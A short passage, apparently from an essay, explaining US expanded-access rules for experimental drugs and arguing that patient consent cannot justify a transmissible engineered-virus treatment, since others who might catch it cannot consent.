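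US rules already do this for some patients. A doctor can ask the FDA to let someone with a life-threatening illness and no good alternative take a drug still in trials. The drug may kill the patient, but so may the disease, and the patient has agreed to the risk. This argument would not cover a treatment made from an engineered virus that could spread between people, because the patient can't consent for everyone who might catch it.
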